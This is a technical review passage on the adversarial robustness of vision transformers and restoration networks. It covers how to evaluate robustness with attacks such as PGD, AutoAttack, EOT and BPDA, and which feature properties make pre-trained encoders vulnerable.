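The number of attack steps can change which model looks most robust. Agnihotri and colleagues included an "Intermediate" network, which is the Baseline network with NAFNet's simplified channel attention but ordinary activation functions. In a weaker attack, with a budget of 2/255, it looked the most robust after one step, at 25.14 dB against 22.54 for NAFNet and 21.38 for the Baseline network. After three steps it was by far the worst, at 10.37 dB against 18.80 and 17.19. Even these figures may overstate the networks' robustness, because the step size of 0.01 was larger than the whole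 budget of about 0.008, and smaller steps might have found more damaging patterns.

### What the remedies recovered

The first remedy was adversarial training, in a cheap form. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked half of each training batch with single-step FGSM at 8/255 and left the other half alone. The network minimised the sum of both errors:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i L\big(G_\theta(y_i^{\text{clean}}), x_i\big) + \sum_j L\big(G_\theta(y_j^{\text{adv}}), x_j\big) .$$

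This raised Restormer's result under a five-step attack from 11.36 to 24.49 dB, with almost no visible artefacts, and lowered its result on untouched photographs by only 1.7 dB. NAFNet lost 3 dB on untouched photographs and reached only 17.33 dB under attack. Ringing remained in the output of NAFNet and the Baseline network.

The second remedy, the "easy fix" of the paper's subtitle, replaces the Intermediate network's smooth activation function, GELU, with the simpler ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without adversarial training, this raised the score under a five-step attack from 6.02 to 13.87 dB, higher than all three main networks. The grid patterns came back at a much larger attack budget of about 20/255. With adversarial training, the ReLU version scored 23.90 dB after five steps and 21.85 dB after twenty, level with Restormer.

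Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that Restormer benefits more from adversarial training because it is larger or because it has self-attention. The second explanation is doubtful because the presence of self-attention doesn't predict which networks do well in their results. With adversarial training, the Intermediate network reached 24.02 dB under a five-step attack, within half a decibel of Restormer, although it has no self-attention. The Baseline network, which differs from the Intermediate network only in the form of channel attention, reached 15.47 dB.

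The remedies may make a network look robust by making it restore less, since a network that barely alters its input can't amplify a perturbation much. The Intermediate network hardly sharpened even unattacked photographs, and the paper describes restored images as "significantly blurry" after the fixes. Users can always skip restoration, so a defended model is worth having only if its output under attack is better than the original blurred photograph.

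The recovered scores are also best read as upper limits. Restormer's score fell by another 2.9 dB between five and twenty attack steps and showed no sign of levelling off, so a longer attack would probably lower it further. All the attacks relied on gradients, and changing the activation function can make gradients less informative without making the network safer. The ReLU result in particular needs a second test with another method, such as perturbations computed on a different network.

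### IPT itself

A limited search of the literature found no direct attack on IPT and no test of IPT as a cleaning step in front of a classifier, though such tests may exist. The Restormer results are not measurements of IPT, which differs from Restormer in its attention and training data and works in small crops. The default activation function in Huawei's IPT code is ReLU, which helped in the deblurring experiment. However, Agnihotri and colleagues tried ReLU in only one architecture, where the attacked output was still poor without adversarial training.

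The missing experiment, an attack on IPT, would not be hard to run. Huawei's release lists separate weights for each of the six tasks, and white-box PGD needs nothing more to attack denoising, deraining and super-resolution. For a direct comparison with Restormer, a researcher could fine-tune the deblurring version of IPT, which reaches 32.58 dB on the same GoPro photographs, and attack it at the same budget of 8/255. The attack would have to cover the whole procedure, including cutting the image into crops and joining the results, because a perturbation computed for a single crop may work less well where crops overlap. Until someone reports such a test, IPT's results on random noise and artificial rain are no reason to trust it with images altered by an attacker.

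## Testing whether a pre-trained model withstands attack

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack might succeed where the tester's attack failed. Random trials cannot replace attacks, because they are likely to miss rare faults that an attacker would deliberately search for. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

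### Stating what the model should withstand

A robustness claim needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For a fine-tuned encoder, a claim specific enough for a test to disprove might be that at least 50% of test images keep their correct label when the attacker has the weights of the encoder and head, knows every preprocessing step, and can shift each colour value by up to 4/255.

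Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions. A private head on a public encoder is a poor secret, because replacing it means retraining and an attacker can learn about it from its outputs.

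The threat model shouldn't include limits on the attacker's computing time either. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) count two models as equally robust if an attack succeeds equally often on both, even if it takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other.

### From clean accuracy to PGD

Testing starts with accuracy on clean images, because a defence that severely reduces it may not be worth using. If the defence can refuse suspicious images, the tester also needs to know how many ordinary images it refuses.

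The choice of attack can decide the result of a test. In *Beyond Pretrained Features*, You, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a ViT-Base with MAE pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, using no defence and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 83.05% |
| FGSM, one step | 28.29% |
| PGD, ten steps of 2/255 | 0.25% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% |

Testing with FGSM alone overstates the classifier's robustness. The classifier keeps about a third of its accuracy under FGSM, but it classifies only about 125 of the 50,000 validation images correctly after ten PGD steps, and none under AutoAttack, which You and colleagues ran on 5,000 of those images. The model and perturbation budget are the same in every row.

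Ten steps were enough to show that an undefended model was vulnerable, but attacking a defended one usually takes more. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't succeed more often. That check can mislead if the step size is wrong, because PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few iterations, sometimes well short of the best result. The tester should therefore vary the step size too.

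Restarts help because PGD can get stuck. The tester runs it from several random points within the budget and counts an image as broken if any run breaks it. The same rule applies when combining different attacks. With $n$ images $x_i$, correct labels $y_i$ and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attack runs,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\; \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big] ,$$

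where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Taking the average for each attack first, and then reporting the lowest average, gives a higher and less honest figure whenever the attacks succeed on different images.

Software can also weaken an attack without the tester noticing. Many attack libraries return the perturbation from the last step, even if an earlier one worked better. AttackBench, the test system in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), keeps the best perturbation instead. It also counts forward and backward passes to compare attacks at the same amount of computation.

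### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings so that the tester no longer makes these choices.

Two of them use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or progress has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. It runs for 100 iterations and does not halve the step during the first 22, which leaves time to explore.

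The two Auto-PGD attacks differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Let $z_i$ be the model's raw score (logit) for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability it assigns to that class. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the model gives the correct class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0 and the whole gradient shrinks towards zero. Computer arithmetic may then round it to exactly zero. Large logits alone can cause this. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model on which PGD hardly worked until they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predicted classes.

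The other Auto-PGD attack therefore uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} ,$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. On another CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD left 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0.00% with DLR. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which aims at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes in turn and needs the four largest logits. Someone testing a head with two or three classes has to substitute another loss, such as the plain difference between the best wrong logit and the correct one.

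The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one, again for nine wrong classes. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defence papers, excluding defences that use randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for 8. Combining several attacks mattered because cross-entropy Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack each did at least 59 points worse than the best component on at least one model.

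AutoAttack also produces the scores for RobustBench, a public leaderboard and library of robust models (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021). The leaderboard's ImageNet test uses 5,000 images, each perturbed by up to 4/255. With that many images, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points. Small samples are much less reliable. In the library's tutorial, two of AutoAttack's four attacks reduce a model's accuracy to 52% on 50 images, although all four together leave it at 59.53% on the complete test set.

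The leaderboard accepts only models that generally have useful gradients, use no randomness when classifying and run no optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much safer. A fine-tuned vision transformer normally qualifies, but if random noise is added to the image before classification, it no longer does, and its AutoAttack score is not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

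Even for models that qualify, Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. A low score is enough to show that the defence fails, but because AutoAttack isn't tailored to the particular defence, a high score needs to be checked with an attack that is.

### Masked gradients

A defence masks gradients when it gives the attacker no useful direction to follow, even though harmful perturbations still exist within the budget. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six completely and one partly.

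They describe three causes. A processing step may have no usable derivative. For example, if a defence rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, changing a red value from 120 to 121 usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero. A defence may also make random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is wrong for the next. Or it may pass the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit.

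For random choices, the attacker averages. Let $t$ be a random transformation of the image, drawn from a distribution $T$. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) follows the gradient of the average output, estimated from $k$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_j(x)) .$$

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) produces a perturbation that works across many random draws, so a new draw at test time rarely undoes it. One defence published at ICLR randomly enlarged and padded each image. The strongest attack its designers tried left 32.8% accuracy, and they considered it computationally impossible to attack the full range of random choices. Athalye and colleagues did so using EOT and reduced accuracy to zero with a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8/255. AutoAttack has a setting for randomised defences that averages 20 gradients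 at each step.

For a step without a useful derivative, the attacker substitutes a similar function that has one. The method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence forwards and uses the substitute only when computing the gradient. Many defences apply a cleaning step $g$ that returns nearly the same image, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the simplest substitute is to pretend that $g$ does nothing:

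$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. The attack works much worse if it also uses the substitute in the forward direction, because it then targets a different system. BPDA defeated JPEG compression and the rounding of colour values. Combined with EOT where needed, it also defeats some purifiers, which clean an image before classification. PixelDefend's accuracy under attack, for example, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

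A restoration transformer such as IPT is differentiable, so an attacker can backpropagate through it when it is placed before a classifier. The attacker usually needs BPDA only if the system rounds or compresses the image between the two.

### Writing an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is final, with full knowledge of it. Most defence papers now include an attack described as adaptive, but many of these attacks are too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used existing techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen defences it tested. These came from leading conferences, and almost all had adaptive evaluations. A common mistake in those evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

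"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" uses simpler attacks than the papers that proposed the defences. The attacks start with plain gradient steps against the whole defence, including any preprocessing, and add complications only when that fails. Much of the work goes into choosing a "consistent" loss, meaning one where a higher value always brings the attack closer to success. Some of the original evaluations used inconsistent losses, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to fool the model.

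If a defence inspects an encoder's features and rejects images that look unusual, it may catch an attack that simply maximises classification error. For such cases, Tramèr and colleagues recommend choosing a real image from another class and changing the input until its features match those of that image. A detector that relies on these features then has little evidence that the input is unusual.

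*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that searches through combinations of known attack techniques. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial images than AutoAttack, and on the others it was about as strong or stronger. This weakens Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. An automated search is therefore worth running after AutoAttack, but it builds on techniques that people extracted from earlier attacks, so a person may still need to study a defence that fails in a new way.

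### Warning signs

Some results make sense only if the attack is failing for the wrong reason. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list several that a reader can look for in a published evaluation:

- FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, although PGD can take many steps within the same budget.
- An attack without gradients, or one computed on a surrogate model, beats a white-box attack.
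- Random sampling within the budget finds harmful perturbations that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Accuracy stays well above chance when the budget is very large.

The last sign is easy to check with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 128/255, which lets an attacker turn any photograph into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives identical images the same label, so its accuracy on a balanced test set of 1,000 classes can be at most 0.1%. If accuracy under PGD is still 20% at that budget, the attack isn't working properly.

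Two CIFAR-10 defences show these signs. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but 67% against adversarial images computed on another model. BPDA then reduced its accuracy to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The other defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the output jump unpredictably. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB failed on every image the network had classified correctly, and the stronger of the two Auto-PGD attacks left accuracy at 32.34%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it at 20.44%.

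*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes another sign of masked gradients, a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and under AutoAttack. The undefended MAE classifier has a gap of 28 points, yet ordinary PGD breaks it almost completely, so its gradients are clearly useful to an attacker. The gap shows that FGSM is a poor measure of the model's robustness, but other signs are needed to determine whether the gradients are masked.

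Passing all these checks doesn't prove robustness. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their entire checklist.

### Expected robustness

A single budget can hide differences between models. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, propose a measure called expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to a target $\varepsilon_g$:

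$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}(f) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}(f)\, d\varepsilon .$$

The tester measures accuracy at several perturbation budgets and joins the points with straight lines. The following example uses two invented models and a target budget of 4/255, with accuracy in per cent.

| Budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | Expected robustness |
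|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 64 | 57 | 49 | 40 | 56.25 |
| Model B | 84 | 75 | 63 | 49 | 34 | 61.5 |

With evenly spaced budgets, the two end values get half weight in the average. Model A averages (35 + 64 + 57 + 49 + 20) / 4 = 56.25 and model B averages (42 + 75 + 63 + 49 + 17) / 4 = 61.5. Model B therefore has the higher average, although model A scores 6 points higher at the full budget.

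Such reversals happen with real models. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-Base to recognise dog breeds. Training at a fixed budget gave higher accuracy at 4/255 than epsilon-scheduling, which raises the budget gradually during training (19.97% versus 15.69%), but lower expected robustness (36.93% versus 41.62%).

Ngnawé and colleagues present the average as the more realistic measure because not every image in use has been attacked. But the average gives every budget equal weight, and a real attacker who can change each value by 4/255 has little reason to stop at 1/255. It may be more useful to ask what share of images an attacker will alter at the full budget. With the figures above, model B makes fewer errors overall unless that share exceeds 70%. If an error on an attacked image is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, model A becomes the better choice once the share passes about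 19%. Ngnawé and colleagues also allow other weightings, and a tester who reports accuracy at each budget lets readers apply their own.

### Ranking models without attacking them

Thorough attacks are slow. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to test one large transformer on 1,000 images with a modern graphics processor. The paper proposes judging robustness by the structure of the gradient. Its method, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), computes one gradient per photograph, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the loss. SGA then reduces the photograph and the gradient to edge maps and measures how well they match. The idea is that a robust model is sensitive along the outlines of objects, while a fragile one is sensitive in scattered places.

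Wang and colleagues tested SGA on 38 models, using ten unlabelled photographs at a time. For each pair of models, they checked whether SGA and a 50-step PGD attack agreed on which was more robust. The two methods agreed on 83.72% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Shuffling the positions of the gradient values lowered agreement to about 62%, which supports the idea that the spatial pattern matters. Ranking 14 image classifiers took about 18 seconds.

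The method did less well on plain vision transformers, the kind of model that most people download. Even with settings chosen to suit each architecture, agreement on public photographs was between 78% and 91% for the groups of plain vision transformers. It was 100% for the ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) and Swin (a transformer that computes attention in local windows) groups, which had only two or three models each. The rankings also continued to differ for one ViT-Large, which came first of seven vision-language models under PGD and usually fifth under SGA.

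SGA could save time for someone with dozens of checkpoints who needs to choose a few for full testing. Wang and colleagues present it as a first stage before attacks or certificates. It cannot replace the full test, because it ranks models without measuring their robust accuracy. If AutoAttack reduced every model in a group to zero accuracy, SGA would still rank one of them first. Its scores can also be compared only within a group that shares the same task and attack conditions. Scores for defended models need extra caution because SGA relies on gradients, so a defence that misleads PGD by masking gradients could mislead SGA as well.

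## Which properties of pre-trained features affect robustness

AutoAttack reduced the undefended MAE classifier's accuracy from 83% to zero, although the classifier relied on the same features for clean and attacked images. Pre-training strengthens any pattern that helps predict a class, a caption or a missing patch, whether or not a small change to the pixels can disrupt it.

### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

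Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put this argument into definitions. Take two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, and let a feature $f$ be any function that gives one number per image. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation in the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$:

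$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature predicts the class well on unmodified images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the class.

An invented example shows why ordinary training favours features that an attacker can easily disrupt. It is modelled on Ilyas and colleagues' analysis of two Gaussian distributions. Suppose each image yields two independent Gaussian measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first measurement alone classifies 84.1% of images correctly, and the second alone classifies 97.7%. The most accurate classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40 and reaches 98.7%. If an attacker can move each measurement by 0.2,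 that classifier's accuracy drops to 8%, while the accuracy of one that uses only the first measurement drops to 79%.

To check whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a random class, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network classified it as that class, and gave it the new label. The new training set looked mislabelled to people, but a fresh network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original set and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they perturbed and relabelled all images of each class as the same other class, so the visible shapes consistently indicated the wrong class, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of the new class.

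If two networks learn the same faint patterns, one perturbation can fool both, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks. In a test of five architectures, those that learned more from the relabelled images were more vulnerable to attacks computed on the original network.

### From a pixel change to a flipped prediction

With a frozen encoder and a linear head, the arithmetic of a successful attack is simple. The encoder turns the image into a feature vector $z$, and a two-class head computes the score $s = w^{\top}z + b$ and chooses a class by its sign. If an attack moves the features by $\Delta z$, the score becomes $s + w^{\top}\Delta z$. A positive prediction flips when

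$$w^{\top}\Delta z < -s , \qquad \text{that is, when the shift against } w \text{ exceeds } \frac{s}{\|w\|_2} .$$

The right-hand quantity is the margin. With $w = (3, -4)$, $b = 0$ and $z = (2, 1)$, the score is 2 and the margin is 2/5 = 0.4. A shift of $(-0.3, 0.3)$, which has a length of 0.42, lowers the score by 2.1 and flips the prediction. A shift of $(8, 6)$ is more than twenty times as long but leaves the score unchanged, because 3 × 8 − 4 × 6 = 0. For more than two classes, $w$ becomes the difference between the weights of the correct class and those of another class.

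A general-purpose encoder can serve many tasks and still be easy to attack in each. It has to preserve many distinctions, and each new head depends on its own direction $w$ in feature space. A perturbation that doesn't change one head's prediction may change another's, so the total distance that features move under attack is a poor measure of robustness unless the tester also knows the head.

A small $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by about $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x s\|_1$, where the norm is the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured this sum for the loss instead of the score, on 10,000 ImageNet images. The sum was smaller in adversarially trained models than in standard ones, by a factor of 53 for ResNet-50 and 104 for the transformer Swin-B.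 All the standard models had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Low sensitivity could be a by-product of adversarial training, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin-B to have small gradients on clean images, without using adversarial examples. It reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. Sensitivity to pixels therefore seems to directly cause much of the fragility.

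### Features, shortcuts and bugs

Ilyas and colleagues worked with supervised classifiers, whereas most widely shared encoders learn without class labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the non-robust patterns are also useful to encoders trained in other ways. They extracted these patterns from a supervised network, built a training set that contained little else, and trained four kinds of encoder on it: supervised, contrastive, MAE and diffusion. They measured each encoder's accuracy with a linear probe and divided it by the accuracy of the same method trained on raw images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four fractions was 0.307 for non-robust patterns and 0.791 for robust ones.

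Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust patterns are shortcuts specific to a particular training method. Consistent with this, attacks transferred well between supervised models with different architectures but poorly between models trained with different methods. Self-supervised encoders can still be attacked, because each method has its own shortcuts and an attacker with the public weights can target the encoder directly.

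Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a feature. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), argue that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On that view, a defender cannot simply remove the non-robust features, because they overlap with the ones worth keeping.

Some attacks don't use patterns in the data at all. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these "bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. To find them, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' outputs into $\tilde f$. Their score is

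$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\text{typical distance between real images of the two classes}} ,$$

where $JS$, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is zero for identical outputs. A score near 1 means that the copies also respond as if the class had changed. A score near 0 means that the attack works only on the network it was computed for.

On CIFAR-10, 64% of successful attacks at a perturbation budget of 1/255 scored below 0.1, compared with 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Most successful attacks exploit bugs when the budget is very small, but manipulate patterns in the data at the budgets that most evaluations use. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that small changes to its weights do not raise the loss, made bugs rarer. But the average perturbation needed to manipulate patterns in the data stayed at 0.013, or about 3/255, while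 adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

Crawford and colleagues also weaken the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary training on images rebuilt from a robust network's features gives a robust classifier. In the replication, such a classifier kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%, so editing the data is not a substitute for adversarial training. These experiments used small images and convolutional networks trained from scratch, so the exact proportions may not hold for a large pre-trained transformer.

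### Transformers and convolutional networks

Early comparisons disagreed on whether vision transformers are more robust than other networks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reported that they kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks under AutoAttack, with one reaching 59.8%. It also found that pre-training on larger datasets did not improve adversarial robustness unless the training included attacks. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood and colleagues, 2021) tested six white-box attacks and found vision transformers just as vulnerable as the alternatives, although attacks rarely transferred between transformers and other networks.

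Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that the comparisons favouring transformers were unfair. Those comparisons were between ViT-Base, with 86 million parameters, and ResNet-50, with 25 million, and the two models also differed in training data, training length and augmentation (random changes to the training images). Bai and colleagues matched ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet alone, for the same number of passes, to about 77% clean accuracy. Then they changed parts of ResNet-50's training or design to see which gaps in robustness would close.

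| Test | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, best variant | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, ε = 0.001, standard training | 17.8% | – | 22.1% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 4/255, standard training | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 4/255, adversarial training | 26.41% | 35.51% | 35.50% |
| Textured patches on up to 10% of the image | 19.7% | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult real photographs) | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
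| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| ImageNet-C (blur, noise, weather), error score | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |

The first row reproduces the early claim, but a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, too small for an ordinary image file to store. At a budget of 4/255, neither network kept any accuracy without adversarial training.

With adversarial training, the activation function accounted for the whole gap. DeiT-S uses the smooth function GELU, and replacing ResNet-50's ReLU with GELU raised its score by 9 points. In the deblurring experiment, Agnihotri and colleagues improved a network by making the opposite switch, from GELU to ReLU. The two results are compatible if ReLU makes gradients less informative, which would hinder an attacker who relies on gradients but also weaken the examples a defender generates for training. The patch result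 was due to training augmentations instead. ResNet-50 overtook DeiT-S once it trained with augmentations that paste pieces of one image into another.

DeiT-S kept its lead on unusual and damaged photographs under every training recipe that Bai and colleagues tried, and it also matched or beat a ResNet twice its size.

Later comparisons did not all agree. *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites work by Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) that also questioned the fairness of earlier tests. But *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark that likewise aligned the training settings, found the opposite of Bai and colleagues' result, with transformers doing better against attacks and worse on natural noise. Since these two careful comparisons disagree on both measures, the ranking probably depends on the training recipe and test set. Any result that favours transformers also calls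 for caution because, according to the survey, most of these tests used attacks designed for convolutional networks.

That a model is a transformer is therefore only weak evidence for or against its adversarial robustness. Adversarial training makes a far larger difference than any gap between the two families in these tests.

### Image frequencies and attention

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests lie. Mondal and Jagtap describe experiments in which Kim and colleagues altered the magnitudes, phases and pixels of images separately. Altering the phases harmed ViT, DeiT and Swin more than ResNet, even when the changes were too small to see.

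Mondal and Jagtap link this weakness to attention, which relates distant patches and so depends on the layout of the whole image. They cite the same dependence on overall shape as one reason transformers cope well with natural changes that distort texture. If they are right, the property that helps transformers process damaged photographs also makes them easier to attack. The frequency experiments measure the weakness but do not show that attention causes it, because the networks also differ in other ways.

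Bai and colleagues offer more direct evidence about attention's effect on robustness, but only for natural changes. They fed the output of a small ResNet into transformer layers to make a hybrid about the size of ResNet-50. The hybrid scored 1.1 points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points higher on Stylized-ImageNet, and the pure transformer scored higher still. No comparable experiment shows that attention protects against an attacker.

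### Natural change and deliberate attack

A model can resist heavy damage and still fail under a tiny attack because the linear head's output depends on the direction of a feature shift as well as its size. In a feature vector of 768 numbers, a shift in a random direction typically has only $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 4%, of its length along any given $w$. Fog or blur could therefore move the features a long way and still stay within the margin, whereas an attacker chooses pixels so that the shift lies along $w$. The 4% is only a rough guide, since real corruptions are not random directions in feature space. Even so, a benchmark score averages over corruptions that were not chosen to change the head's output.

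Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen class token of their 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model. It reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet and had the best result in their comparison on ImageNet-C, with an error score of 19.6. On ObjectNet, another test with unusual photographs, it beat its predecessor DINOv2 by 13 points. These are large gains in robustness to natural change, but the tests don't measure robustness to PGD attacks.

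In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2026) attacked a system that uses DINOv2 to detect defects in manufactured objects. A frozen DINOv2 ViT-Small encodes a few pictures of faultless items, and the system stores their patch features. It then compares each patch of a new picture with its nearest stored neighbour and averages the largest 1% of distances to get a defect score. Gradients through a nearest-neighbour search are noisy, so Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict the distances and ran PGD through that network.

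They report AUROC, the probability that a random defective item gets a higher anomaly score than a random faultless one. With four reference pictures per object type, it was 97.5% on clean images of the MVTec-AD benchmark and 25.8% after 20 PGD steps at 8/255. Guessing would give 50%. The attack reversed the ranking, so defective items usually scored as more normal than faultless ones.

*Backbone is All You Need* (2026), which describes attacks on detectors of synthetic images, reports a less severe failure. Neither of the two strongest attacks succeeded more than 62% of the time against the detector built on DINOv2. The paper attributes this to the "intrinsic stability" of DINOv2's features, which is hard to reconcile with the results for the defect detector, since it used features from the same model family. A simpler possibility is that the margins between classes differ in the two tasks,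 or that the attacks suited one task better. Either way, a detector that misses up to 62% of attacked images would be unsafe to rely on.

### Growth across layers and backbone size

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) tracked perturbations through the 12 layers of a ViT-Base. They took 500 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 100 classes, and altered each one until its final class token closely matched that of a randomly chosen target image. They then measured the cosine similarity between the tokens of the original and altered images at every layer.

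In layers 0 to 2, the tokens of the original and altered images were nearly the same, with at least 80% of patch tokens at a similarity above 0.8. They gradually became less similar in layers 3 to 8. In layers 9 to 11, the similarity of the class tokens fell sharply, and the altered image's class token moved towards the target's. The change appeared earlier in the small two-layer networks inside each layer than in the attention operations. The layer outputs, which also include each layer's input, stayed closer to the original.

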